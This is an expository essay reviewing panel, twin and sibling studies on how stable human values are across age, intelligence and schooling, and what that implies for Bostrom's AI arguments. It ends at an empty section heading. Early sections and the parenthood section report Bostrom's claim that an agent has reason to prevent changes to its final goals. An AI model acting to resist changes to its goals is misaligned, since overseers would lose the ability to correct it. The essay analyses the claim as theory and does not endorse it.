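# How stable human values are across life and learning: the evidence from psychology and social science, and its use in arguments about AI

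## The question, and how values and their stability are measured

Psychologists define values as the broad goals that a person treats as important across situations, such as security, independence, or the welfare of other people. According to *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023), Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published the first psychological theory of values in 1931. Researchers have since asked the same people the same questions years apart to see how much their answers change. The results bear on whether an AI agent would keep its values as it learns more and reasons better.

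In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives one argument for answering yes. He points out that an agent is more likely to work towards its present final goals (the things it wants for their own sake) in the future if it still has them then, which gives it a reason now to prevent any change to them. For example, an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi can foresee that it would calculate fewer digits if it came to care about counting grains of sand instead. Bostrom calls this reason goal-content integrity.

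He limits the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely swap one means for another as it learns. An agent may also have reason to change even a final goal: to make its promises credible to partners who can inspect its goals, to please or thwart others who care what those goals are, to become the compassionate sort of agent it already wants to be, or to free the storage taken up by some part of its goals that it will hardly ever use. He remarks that people often seem happy to let their values drift. The argument also gives an agent only a motive to prevent changes to its final goals, and doesn't show that the agent would notice a change coming or be able to stop it.

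Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a separate claim, that almost any final goal could, in principle, be paired with almost any degree of intelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and he leaves open whether full rationality requires anything more. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, so a correlation between intelligence and values among actual people would not refute it. It also does not settle whether goals last, because becoming more intelligent might change an agent's goals even if intelligence does not dictate any particular ones.

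Humans are the natural test case because they start life knowing little, learn for decades, differ widely in measured intelligence and can answer questions about what matters to them. But Bostrom himself gives a reason to be cautious about this sample. He pictures all human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours.

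### What counts as a value

Most current research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. People's values differ mainly in their relative importance. Nearly everyone thinks well of both honesty and pleasure, for example, but people differ in which they choose when the two conflict.

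An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as immigration or a political party. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe attitudes as partly a means of expressing values, which helps to explain why the two are correlated. For example, people who value everyone's welfare tend to view immigrants more favourably, and people who value tradition and security tend to view them less favourably. But attitudes also depend on beliefs about the facts. A voter who opposes immigration because she cares about security may come to believe that immigrants make her town no less safe, and change her mind about immigration while still caring as much about security.

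Survey researchers have still often inferred values from attitude questions, and Schwartz describes how this can mislead them. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's four-item battery sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they choose for their country. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A researcher who followed the same people with such a battery could easily mistake a change in the economy for a change in their values.

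A personality trait is a tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, use kindness to show how traits differ from values. A person with the trait tends to act kindly, while a person with the value regards being kind as an important goal. People often have both, but someone can want to be kinder than they are.

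Beliefs about means are harder to separate out. Steinert explains that the psychologist Milton Rokeach listed desirable end-states, such as self-respect, separately from preferred ways of behaving, such as politeness, that serve as means to them. Schwartz found no support for treating ways of behaving as a separate class of values and dropped the division. His questionnaires therefore do not distinguish wanting wealth for its own sake from wanting it for the safety it buys. Someone who wanted wealth for safety may rate it lower once she has a good pension, without any change in her final goals, which are the only goals that Bostrom's argument covers.

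### Schwartz's circle and his questionnaires

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival of groups. He grouped the ten into four higher-order values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021) summarizes the scheme.

| Higher-order value | Basic values | What they aim at |
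|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of all people and of nature; the welfare of people close to oneself |
| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | Respect for inherited customs; restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking rules; safety and order |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Control over people and resources; success by society's standards |
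| Openness to change | Stimulation, self-direction | Novelty and challenge; independent thought and action |

The tenth value, hedonism, is the pursuit of pleasure and lies between self-enhancement and openness to change. The rows form a circle, with the last next to the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, but those on opposite sides conflict: self-transcendence with self-enhancement, and conservation with openness to change.

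The conflict is practical rather than logical, since a person can value both freedom and obedience without contradiction. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, give the example of an employee whose superior asks for something objectionable. Complying serves conformity and security at the expense of self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. An employee who values both sides will feel torn each time, and Bardi and colleagues expect this repeated discomfort to weaken one of the two values.

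Schwartz reports the circular pattern in samples from 67 countries. He treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they like, and his later version has nineteen values. For example, it splits universalism into tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and care for nature.

The older of Schwartz's two main questionnaires, the Schwartz Value Survey, has people rate 57 abstract terms, such as "social justice", as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). People with little schooling find this difficult. Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes a person in a sentence or two, such as a man who thinks it is important to be rich and wants a lot of money and expensive things. Respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" on a six-step scale from "very much like me"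 to "not like me at all". Schwartz deliberately had respondents compare the portrait to themselves so that they would focus on the goals it describes. If they compared themselves to the portrait, they would think of many facts about themselves that it leaves out.

The version that Schwartz designed for the European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey, has 21 portraits, with three for universalism and two for each of the other values. Scores from so few items are noisy, so researchers often pool them into the four higher-order values. Some people also tick "like me" for nearly everything. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average answer from all of that person's scores, which leaves the relative importance of each value. A score can then fall merely because the person's other values have risen.

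### Rank order, averages and a person's own priorities

Values can be stable in different senses. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the average importance a group gives to a value. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their positions relative to one another on that value. Researchers express it as a correlation between two dates, where 1 means the order is perfectly preserved and 0 means the two sets of positions are unrelated. They can also measure stability within one person by correlating her ordering of the ten values at two dates.

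These measures can give completely different results. Suppose four people rate the importance of security and hedonism from 1 to 6, at age twenty and again at forty.

| Person | Security at 20 | Security at 40 | Hedonism at 20 | Hedonism at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.25 |

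Everyone's rating of security has risen by two points and their rating of hedonism has fallen by two. Of the four people, D still rates security highest and A lowest, so the rank-order correlation is exactly 1 for both values. But all four now put security first, where before they put hedonism first. Conversely, the average may not move at all if half of a group comes to care more about security and the other half less. Bostrom's argument is about one agent and its goals, so a high rank-order correlation alone is weak evidence for it.

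People in most countries put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' orderings will usually correlate. A high within-person correlation is therefore partly due to the ordering that people share. Researchers also calculate a "distinctive" stability, which removes this shared ordering. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2025) found an average stability of 0.66 before removing it and 0.45 after.

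### What a correlation of 0.70 means

Take a rank-order correlation of 0.70, close to the average of 0.69 that Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, found over four years. If the scores at the two dates jointly follow a normal distribution, the share of people above the median at first who are still above it later is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

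where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For *r* = 0.70 the arcsine is about 0.775, and the share comes to about 75%. Pure chance would give 50%. So a correlation that sounds high still puts a quarter of the original upper half in the lower half at the second date.

Some of those people only appear to have moved, because every score contains noise from things like a passing mood, a misread item or a toss-up between two neighbouring answers. This noise differs from one date to the next, so it lowers the correlation even if nobody has changed. Psychologists describe it through reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They can estimate reliability by giving the same questionnaire twice within a few weeks, before values have had much time to shift. Schwartz reports two such studies of students who took the Portrait Values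 Questionnaire. The correlations for the ten values average about 0.81 over two weeks in Israel and 0.73 over six weeks in Germany.

The correction for the noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If reliability is 0.80 at both dates, the corrected correlation is 0.70/√(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.875, and the share still above the median rises to about 84%. Lower reliability means a larger correction, so with the German average of 0.73 the corrected correlation would be about 0.96 and the share about 91%.

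The correction can also overshoot. It assumes that the errors at the two dates are unrelated, but a person may misunderstand the same item in the same way both times. Such consistent errors raise the observed correlation, and the division then magnifies the increase. Real change during the weeks between the two sittings is also counted as noise. Cronbach's alpha, another very common estimate of reliability, measures how closely the items for one value agree with one another. It averages only 0.57 for the 21-item questionnaire, and dividing 0.70 by that would give 1.23, which is impossible for a correlation. Alpha is low here partly because Schwartz picked items to cover different sides of a value (wealth and authority in the case of power) rather than to repeat each other, so it understates how repeatable the scores are.

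### The limits of self-report

These figures all depend on what people say about themselves, and people may claim values they do not hold. Schwartz replies that value scores relate in the predicted ways to things people do, such as choosing a university subject or voting. He adds that in Finland and Israel, people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to how important they said their values were. However, Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had followed the path from values through attitudes to behaviour observed by researchers rather than reported by respondents.

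The choice of questionnaire also affects the scores. When Israeli students answered both of Schwartz's questionnaires, the correlation between the two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Values are hard to measure partly because they are by nature things people approve of. Respondents rate most of them between "somewhat important" and "very important", which leaves little room to record a further rise. Lake and colleagues get around this with a forced choice, in which respondents see a series of five-value sets and pick the most and least important value in each.

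People can mean different things by the same value word, whichever scale is used. Hanel and colleagues describe a study in which people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom thought of situations where a given value was relevant. For equality, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of abolishing racism. Even within one country, it was rare for more than half the participants to mention the same example. A person could also give equality the same rating at twenty and at sixty but mean something quite different by it.

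## Studies that follow the same people for years

Panel studies, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly over years, now cover ages from 15 to over 80. Their results are broadly consistent in showing that values are least settled in the young, but differ on when values finish settling. Psychologists long assumed that this happens in early adulthood and that values change little afterwards.

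### Adolescents and young adults

Vecchione and colleagues questioned 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys, four times between the ages of 15 and 18, using Schwartz's list of nineteen values. Rank-order correlations over the three years ran from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for obedience to rules. By the formula given earlier, the lowest figure means that only about 60% of the students in the upper half for freedom of action at the start were still there at the end, against 50% by chance. Relative to the students' other values, dominance over others and care for nature became more important, while benevolence, stimulation, hedonism and concern for one's public image became less so.

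Young adults' values are more stable. Vecchione and colleagues followed 270 people from age 20 to 28, and the average rank-order correlation rose from 0.69 over the first four years to 0.77 over the next four. Individuals' own orderings of the ten values also became more stable. For three-quarters of people, the orderings at the start and end of the first interval correlated above 0.45, and in the second interval three-quarters were above 0.61. Over the eight years, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important on average, while achievement became less important.

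### Dutch and German adults

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The surveys used Rokeach's older list of values, which the researchers sorted into nine of Schwartz's ten values. Some of the resulting scores rest on few items, and stimulation rests on only one, "an exciting life". The rank-order correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

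| Generation | Years of birth | People | Rank-order correlation over 12 years | Average correlation of a person's own ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 1980–1992 | 106 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Generation X | 1965–1979 | 343 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Baby-boomers | 1946–1964 | 865 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Silent generation | 1925–1945 | 285 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Average scores also changed most among the Millennials. The estimates imply that stimulation fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale over the twelve years, relative to their other values, and that security rose by about a third of a point. The oldest generation's averages hardly changed. But the study included only 106 Millennials, and it kept only people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who answered in 2008. People who stay in a panel that long may well lead steadier lives than those who drop out.

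Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found change in all four higher-order values up to about the age of forty. They analysed two German panels. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers, most of them highly educated, from an average age of 28 in 1999 to 46 in 2017. Conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. Openness to change dipped from 4.76 to 4.58 in their thirties and returned to 4.76 by their mid-forties, so a study that stopped after ten years would have shown a decline.

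The other panel, a representative survey of German households, included 7,833 people of about the same generation, questioned between 1990 and 2016. Only 22% gave answers spanning the whole period. Average scores changed fastest between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties and had levelled off by the late forties. People's rank order also became more stable with age. For conservation, the correlation between scores at ages 21 and 23 was 0.46, while the correlation between scores at 42 and 46 was 0.72. Everyone in both panels was born between 1965 and 1978, so the study cannot separate the effects of being thirty from the effects of living in Germany around the time they reached that age.

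Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, found no age at which values stop changing. They also used the Dutch panel, but included all 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who had answered the value questions at least once between 2008 and 2019. Universalism became more important at every age, by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. Stimulation and achievement fell among younger adults and levelled off among older ones. Benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults but fell among older ones, which the researchers had not expected.

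The three studies disagree partly because of how they measured values. People can keep their rank order within a group while the group's averages change, and the studies used different items. Together, they make it likely that values change fastest before the mid-thirties and then keep changing slowly, at least in some respects.

### Ageing or generation

The two Dutch studies use the same panel, but Leijen and colleagues attribute the differences between old and young mainly to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mainly to age. Researchers cannot settle this from the data alone, because a person's age is always the year of the survey minus the year of birth. They have to make assumptions to separate the effects of ageing, generation and the events of the period. Leijen and colleagues sorted people into four generations and measured age only within each. Smallenbroek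 and Stanciu used ten narrower birth groups, modelled age directly and adjusted for unemployment and economic growth.

Neither study found that hedonism declines with age. Leijen and colleagues found no significant change within any generation over twelve years, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a slight rise. But hedonism matters more to later generations, so a researcher who compared 25-year-olds with 70-year-olds in a single year could easily have mistakenly concluded that people care less about pleasure as they age.

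*How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a cross-sectional study by Andrés Gvirtz and colleagues, who analysed answers to an online survey hosted by *Time* magazine from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. Older people gave more weight to conservation, and younger people to openness and self-enhancement. Even in a study this large, the differences could be generational, because it compared different people at one time. The sample was also mostly young and American.

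However, a sample that large can show details that smaller panels miss. Within conformity, older people cared more about respect but less about behaving properly. Within benevolence, they cared more about being attuned to others' needs but less about actively helping. Scores on the four higher-order values accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's ages, and the twenty separate items for about 12%. Panels that pool their items may therefore understate change. For example, if a woman came to care more about respect and less about proper behaviour, her conformity score could stay the same.

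### How values change together

Bardi and colleagues tested whether each value changes independently of the rest. They gave questionnaires twice to 811 high-school students in and around Germany, nine months apart; to two groups of British students, three months and a year apart; and to 135 Australian adults, two years apart. They calculated how much each person's score on each value had changed, then looked at which changes went together. In all four groups, the pattern of changes came close to Schwartz's circle. For example, people whose conformity rose typically gained a little on security and lost on self-direction.

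Both studies by Vecchione and colleagues found the same circular pattern in how individuals' values changed, with some exceptions. Among the students questioned three months apart, those who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less, although the two are neighbours on the circle. Group averages need not follow the pattern. The adolescents' average scores for dominance and for care for nature both rose, although these values are on opposite sides of the circle. The two rises may have come from different students.

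Part of the pattern comes from how the scores were calculated. Three of the four studies adjusted each person's scores so that the changes summed to zero, which meant that a rise in one value had to be matched by a fall elsewhere. Bardi and colleagues reply that the adjustment doesn't determine where the fall occurs, and that it tended to occur on the opposite side of the circle. This is a good reply about how people rank their values, but it leaves open whether someone who now puts security ahead of freedom cares less about freedom than she used to, or just cares more about security.

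### Life events

The Australian adults also completed a checklist of 33 life-changing events, weighted from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher totals tended to have changed their values more, with a correlation of 0.25. Older people tended to have changed less, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.15. Together, event totals and age accounted for only about 8% of the differences in how much people changed, and the totals did not predict the direction of the change.

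*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies of education, emigration, war, economic crises and other events. It expressed each change as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the averages before and after, in standard deviations. Across all events, *g* ranged from 0.30 for openness to change to 0.40 for conservation. In studies that recorded only the passing of time, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.46, so most events in this collection seem to add little to the change that occurs over time anyway. The exceptions are war and terrorism, with a *g* of 0.94 for conservation, and regional economic upheaval, with 0.79. These figures are based on three and two samples, respectively.

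It is also unclear whether the figures measure increases in importance or only the size of the changes. The second seems more likely, because Pop and David set out to detect change in either direction, and all four groups of values show positive effects, including those that oppose each other. If so, ordinary measurement error will have inflated the figures.

### Whether the changes last

A change between two dates may also be real but temporary. Bardi and colleagues describe Finnish surveys in which security values rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to their earlier level. Researchers need to measure values on at least three dates to distinguish a temporary change from a lasting one.

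Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test for this. They compare two models of how someone answers the same question year after year. In the first, which they call active updating, the person starts from the previous answer and adjusts it:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *v*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the answer at date *t* and *v*(*t*) is the effect of whatever has happened since the last one. Each adjustment carries over into all later answers. In the second model, settled dispositions, the person has a fixed tendency *U* and departs from it only temporarily:

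*y*(*t*) = *U* + *v*(*t*)

Suppose a man agrees at his first interview that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home, then disagrees at his second. If he has changed his mind, then once we know his second answer, the first doesn't help us predict his third. If he has a settled view despite the different answers, the first and second predict the third equally well.

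Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed the same people three times between 2006 and 2014. Most questions fitted the settled model better, so most of the apparent change was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and it was more common in public behaviour, such as going to church or belonging to a party, than in private attitudes. A settled tendency isn't necessarily a strong conviction, because someone with no real opinion can also give answers that vary around a fixed average.

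These questions were not about values, but the Dutch correlations allow a rough check on values themselves. If each survey's answers depended only on those in the survey before, the correlation over twelve years would be about the product of the six correlations between neighbouring surveys, which is 0.02. If everyone kept returning to a fixed level, it would be about the same as between neighbouring surveys, 0.53. The actual figure of 0.44 is much closer to the second. (The first calculation is too harsh on updating, because it treats measurement error as if it were lasting change.)

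The same figures also show that some change lasted. If measurement error is about equally large at every date, dividing the twelve-year correlation by the shorter one cancels it out. The result, 0.83, is then a rough upper limit on what the twelve-year correlation would be without measurement error. Even at that limit, nearly a fifth of the people who began in the upper half on a given value would have moved to the lower half.

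Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that about half of the variation in the value scores they analyzed lay within individuals rather than between them. They treat this as evidence that values change in adulthood. But steady trends specific to individuals accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variation. Much of the remaining within-person variation is probably temporary fluctuation or error.

Short panels can miss slow change, and the American interviews followed each person for only about four years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, reexamined attitudes and values using six long-running panels. Lersch found that lasting changes within individuals were small compared with the stable differences between them, but that people kept changing in lasting ways as they moved through life. Their answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year.

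### Parenthood and Bostrom's claim about drift

Bostrom remarks that people often let their final goals drift, and he gives parenthood as an example. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't yet particularly value it or even like children. They seem to be knowingly accepting a new final goal, but Bostrom suggests that they may still be serving an older one, such as a wish to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Or they may want the experience and social role of a parent, which bring the new goal with them. He adds that people may often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

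He cites only one work of psychology in this passage, Forgas and colleagues (2009), as an introduction to research on adaptive preferences, where people come to want what is available to them. That research is about how preferences form, so it does not measure how much parents' values change.

The panels offer only indirect evidence on whether having children changes people's values. Leijen and colleagues suggest that it may have triggered some of the change among Millennials, but they did not compare parents with people without children. Pop and David looked for studies of births and report no significant effect of having a child, possibly because they excluded any analysis based on a single study. Among the German activists, conservation values rose over the same years that the share with children rose from 19% to 63%.

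The German household panel comes closest to Bostrom's example because it measured conservation with just two questions, on the importance of having children and of a happy marriage or partnership. Average ratings rose from about 3.1 to 3.5 on a four-point scale between the ages of about 21 and 45, so people came to value family life more over the years in which many of them had families. But the study did not report results for parents separately, and those who already cared most about having children may have been the most likely to have them.

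Schwartz's questionnaires would probably miss the change that Bostrom describes. A new mother may rate benevolence just as she did before, even though the people close to her now include a child she would give up almost anything for. Whether she has a new final goal depends on how finely one describes goals. If caring about this particular child counts as a separate goal, then people ordinarily gain new final goals during their lives, and stable value scores are no evidence against this. If only broad goals count, the panel studies support a weaker claim than Bostrom's, that priorities shift slowly and part of the shift lasts. None of these studies reports whether people were happy to let their priorities change.

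### Whether stability is an illusion of hindsight

Writers on AI alignment have also disputed whether human values are stable at all. In an online debate about what human minds can teach AI researchers, one participant objected that people look back, find the parts of themselves that lasted, and label those their values. His example was contraception. Before it existed, people seemed to value a bundle that included sex and having children. Once they could have one without the other, many kept the first and dropped the second, and they now tend to see this as consistent with what people had really valued all along. He thought a survey taken before contraception would have given mixed answers.

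His opponent asked whether, if he had pills that could change his values to anything at all and understood what each would do, he would really choose one that left him with values almost completely at odds with his present ones. This is close to Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity, and like that argument, it doesn't cover changes that a person does not foresee. On contraception, the opponent answered that the desires for sex and for children probably came from different kinds of past reinforcement, so he saw no single value that people had corrupted.

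Panel data avoid the simplest version of the hindsight problem. Researchers fix the list of values in advance and record each rating at the time, so nobody can later drop the values that faded and count only those that lasted. For example, the data show that the Dutch Millennials' rating of an exciting life fell. If people's values looked stable only because they kept revising their account of the past, ratings recorded twelve years apart should show little relation to each other, but they correlate at 0.44.

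The contraception example is harder to answer. The values on Schwartz's list are very broad, partly because he wanted values that people hold in every culture. A couple who once saw children as inseparable from marriage, and later decided to have none, could give hedonism, benevolence and tradition the same ratings before and after. The questionnaire would show stable values, but the objector would say that the couple had kept the words and changed what they wanted. He also claimed that if people could modify themselves without limit and become far more intelligent, the parts of them that stayed stable would probably include little of what they value now, but no panel study has followed people through a change like that.

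## Whether intelligence and education change values

Researchers cannot yet make an adult much more intelligent and see whether her values change, so they have compared people who already differ in intelligence and followed people through school and university. Comparing people who differ in intelligence can show that more intelligent people have different values, but not that greater intelligence would change anyone's values. For example, if liberal parents tended to have more intelligent children, intelligence and liberal views would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

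### How more intelligent people differ

Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, reports on a study of more than 15,000 Australian adults that measured values of the kind on Schwartz's list. In the study, more intelligent adults gave more weight to self-direction, benevolence and universalism, and less to security, tradition and conformity.

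*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) seems to contradict part of this. The researchers gave 1,320 British adults tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning and a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to six kinds of intuition: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match contributions), loyalty, authority and purity. According to *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025), people who did better on the tests rated all six as less important, including care and equality. The differences were modest but appeared in two separate samples.

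The two results may be compatible. Suppose one person rates care 5 and authority 4, while a more intelligent person rates them 4.5 and 2.5. The second person gives both lower ratings but puts care further ahead of authority. Subtracting each person's average answer from their ratings, as researchers often do with Schwartz's questionnaires, would give her the higher score for care. More intelligent people may also use the top of the scale less often, in which case they may care as much as anyone else.

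Much of the other research concerns attitudes. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) compared the intelligence of 7,070 British people at age 10 with their attitudes at age 30. Those who had scored higher as children were more opposed to racism, more supportive of working women, more socially liberal and more trusting of democracy. Educational qualifications explained part of the link, but occupational class explained none of it. The participants' attitudes at 30 cannot have affected their test scores at 10, but their families could have affected both.

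The differences are not large. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, cites meta-analyses that put the correlation between intelligence and right-wing attitudes between −0.20 and −0.25. By the formula given earlier, about 56 to 58% of the more intelligent half of a population would be in the less right-wing half. In Clearer Thinking's own data, intelligence correlated at 0.23 with progressive views on social questions but only 0.11 on fiscal ones.

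### What twins and siblings add

In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) measured behaviour from official records instead of self-reports. Their data cover 1.2 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1979, nearly all of whom took an intelligence test for military service at 18 or 19. The records show whether each man later gave to charity, voted in the 2009 European election, or lived in a household with a car that could run on a fuel such as ethanol or electricity.

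They then compared each man with his twin in 5,890 pairs. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was for men who scored one standard deviation (about 15 IQ points) higher.

| Behaviour | Among all men | Within pairs of twins |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

These are relative increases. For example, the 41% is a rise in the share of men giving to charity from about 17 in 100 to about 24 in 100.

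Twins usually have the same parents, home, neighbourhood and schools, so these cannot explain why the cleverer twin gave more often. The links between intelligence and both giving and voting were weaker within twin pairs than among men in general, which suggests that shared background accounts for much of the general link. But twins can have different friends and illnesses, and fraternal twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people. Elinder and Erixson did not separate fraternal from identical twins, so genes could explain part of the remaining link. They controlled for personality, as assessed at enlistment, but had no measure of empathy, which other researchers have linked to both intelligence and helping.

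People also vote and give to charity for many reasons, so these behaviors are imperfect measures of values. A separate survey asked 581 men who had taken the enlistment test how altruistic they were, which is closer to a measure of values but relies on self-report. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. Elinder and Erixson also review experiments in which people decide how much money to share or contribute to a common pot. More intelligent people gave more in some experiments and less in others, and a few found no difference.

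Siblings can also be compared genetically. A polygenic score adds up many small variations in a person's DNA that are correlated with a trait such as intelligence. Each child inherits a random mix of their parents' variants, so differences in upbringing cannot explain why one sibling has a higher score than another. In an interview for PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*, the researcher Tobias Edwards said that siblings with higher scores for intelligence and education tend to be more liberal. He cautioned that some of the variants may not affect intelligence and could be linked to political beliefs in some other way.

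Even an ideal twin study compares two different people, so it does not show that either of them changed their values. Teachers and employers may have treated the more intelligent twin differently throughout life, and that treatment may explain a difference in the twins' values.

### When ability and schooling change

Studies of old age are the closest researchers have come to observing intelligence itself change. Elinder and Erixson describe a study by Russell James (2011), which found in repeated surveys of elderly Americans that people gave less to charity as their cognitive ability declined. Giving is a behaviour, however, and people who can no longer manage their bank accounts may give less even if they care as much as before.

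Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024), in *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, followed 2,769 young people from Minnesota families, measuring their traditional attitudes to matters such as obscenity, religious authority and parental discipline at ages 17, 24 and 29. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* that intelligence had no relation to these attitudes at 17. Those who then went to college became less traditional, and the most intelligent of them changed the most. Those who never went became slightly more traditional, and their intelligence made no difference to how much they changed.

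Intelligent young people who skipped college did not move away from tradition as those who attended did, which suggests that sharper reasoning alone is not enough to cause the change. Isen and colleagues suggest that intelligent students absorb more of what their professors teach. They also suggest that such students may be quicker to notice which views carry prestige, and so may have changed only what they say. College students also differ from other people their age in ways the study could not control. People who skip college often marry and have children younger, which may make them more traditional.

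The link between intelligence and trust also seems to depend on circumstances. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* reports that more intelligent people are more trusting in rich countries, but the link is much weaker in poorer ones. One of the researchers suggests that people in unstable or violent places have fewer chances to learn that trust is beneficial.

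### Before and after university

Scott (2022), in *Does university make you more liberal?*, compared the same people's attitudes before and after they gained a degree. He used a study that has followed people born in Britain in one week of 1970, and took their answers at the ages of 16, 26, 30 and 42. His basic model is

*y*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *g*(*t*) + *b* × *x*(*i*, *t*) + error

where *y*(*i*, *t*) is person *i*'s score at age *t*, *a*(*i*) is that person's own constant level, and *g*(*t*) is the change common to everyone by that age. The term *x*(*i*, *t*) is 0 until the person has a degree and 1 afterwards, so *b* measures how much further graduates moved than everyone else. Anything constant about a person, such as family background, goes into *a*(*i*) and cannot distort the result unless its influence changes with age. If future graduates would have become less authoritarian in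 their twenties anyway, for example, the model would wrongly credit the degree.

Graduates' authoritarianism fell by about 0.3 standard deviations relative to non-graduates, and their racial prejudice by about 0.15. They also became more right-wing on economic questions, by just over 0.15 among the 1,520 people who answered everything, or by about 0.35 when Scott estimated the missing answers for a much larger group. The changes came early and lasted. Scott calls these political values, but they are attitudes, because the questions concern particular matters such as the death penalty and redistributing income.

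The shift on economics may have more to do with money than with learning. Graduates tend to earn more, and someone who turns against redistribution once she would have to pay for it may still want the same things. The timing fits this explanation. In Scott's raw averages, graduates looked slightly more left-wing at 26 and more right-wing at 30. Simon, Devine and Furlong (2025) used another British panel and found that students' attitudes moved subtly to the left.

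### Siblings with different schooling

Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, compared graduates with their siblings who had no degree. She used British household surveys from 1994 to 2020 that recorded attitudes on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how far graduates differed from non-graduates, and positive numbers mean that graduates were more liberal or left-wing.

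| Attitude | No controls | Controls for recorded background and earlier attitudes | Between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| The environment | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| The economy | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The gaps between siblings are small, which suggests that most of the difference comes from the kinds of families that send children to university. But the samples are small, with only 268 people for the environment, and none of the three sibling figures differs significantly from zero. Simon concludes that university has small real effects on attitudes to gender and the environment, because estimates of this size would have been significant in a sample as large as the full sample. This reasoning is weak, because a larger sample could easily have produced a different estimate. For gender equality, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to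 0.18, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one as large as the 0.18 in the middle column.

Simon's results do not necessarily conflict with Scott's. Simon controlled for people's later occupations, which removes any change that came about through graduates' jobs, while Scott included that change. Both asked about the economy, but their other questions covered different topics. Also, if a graduate persuades her brother of her new views, the gap between them shrinks even though university has changed them both.

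### Longer compulsory schooling

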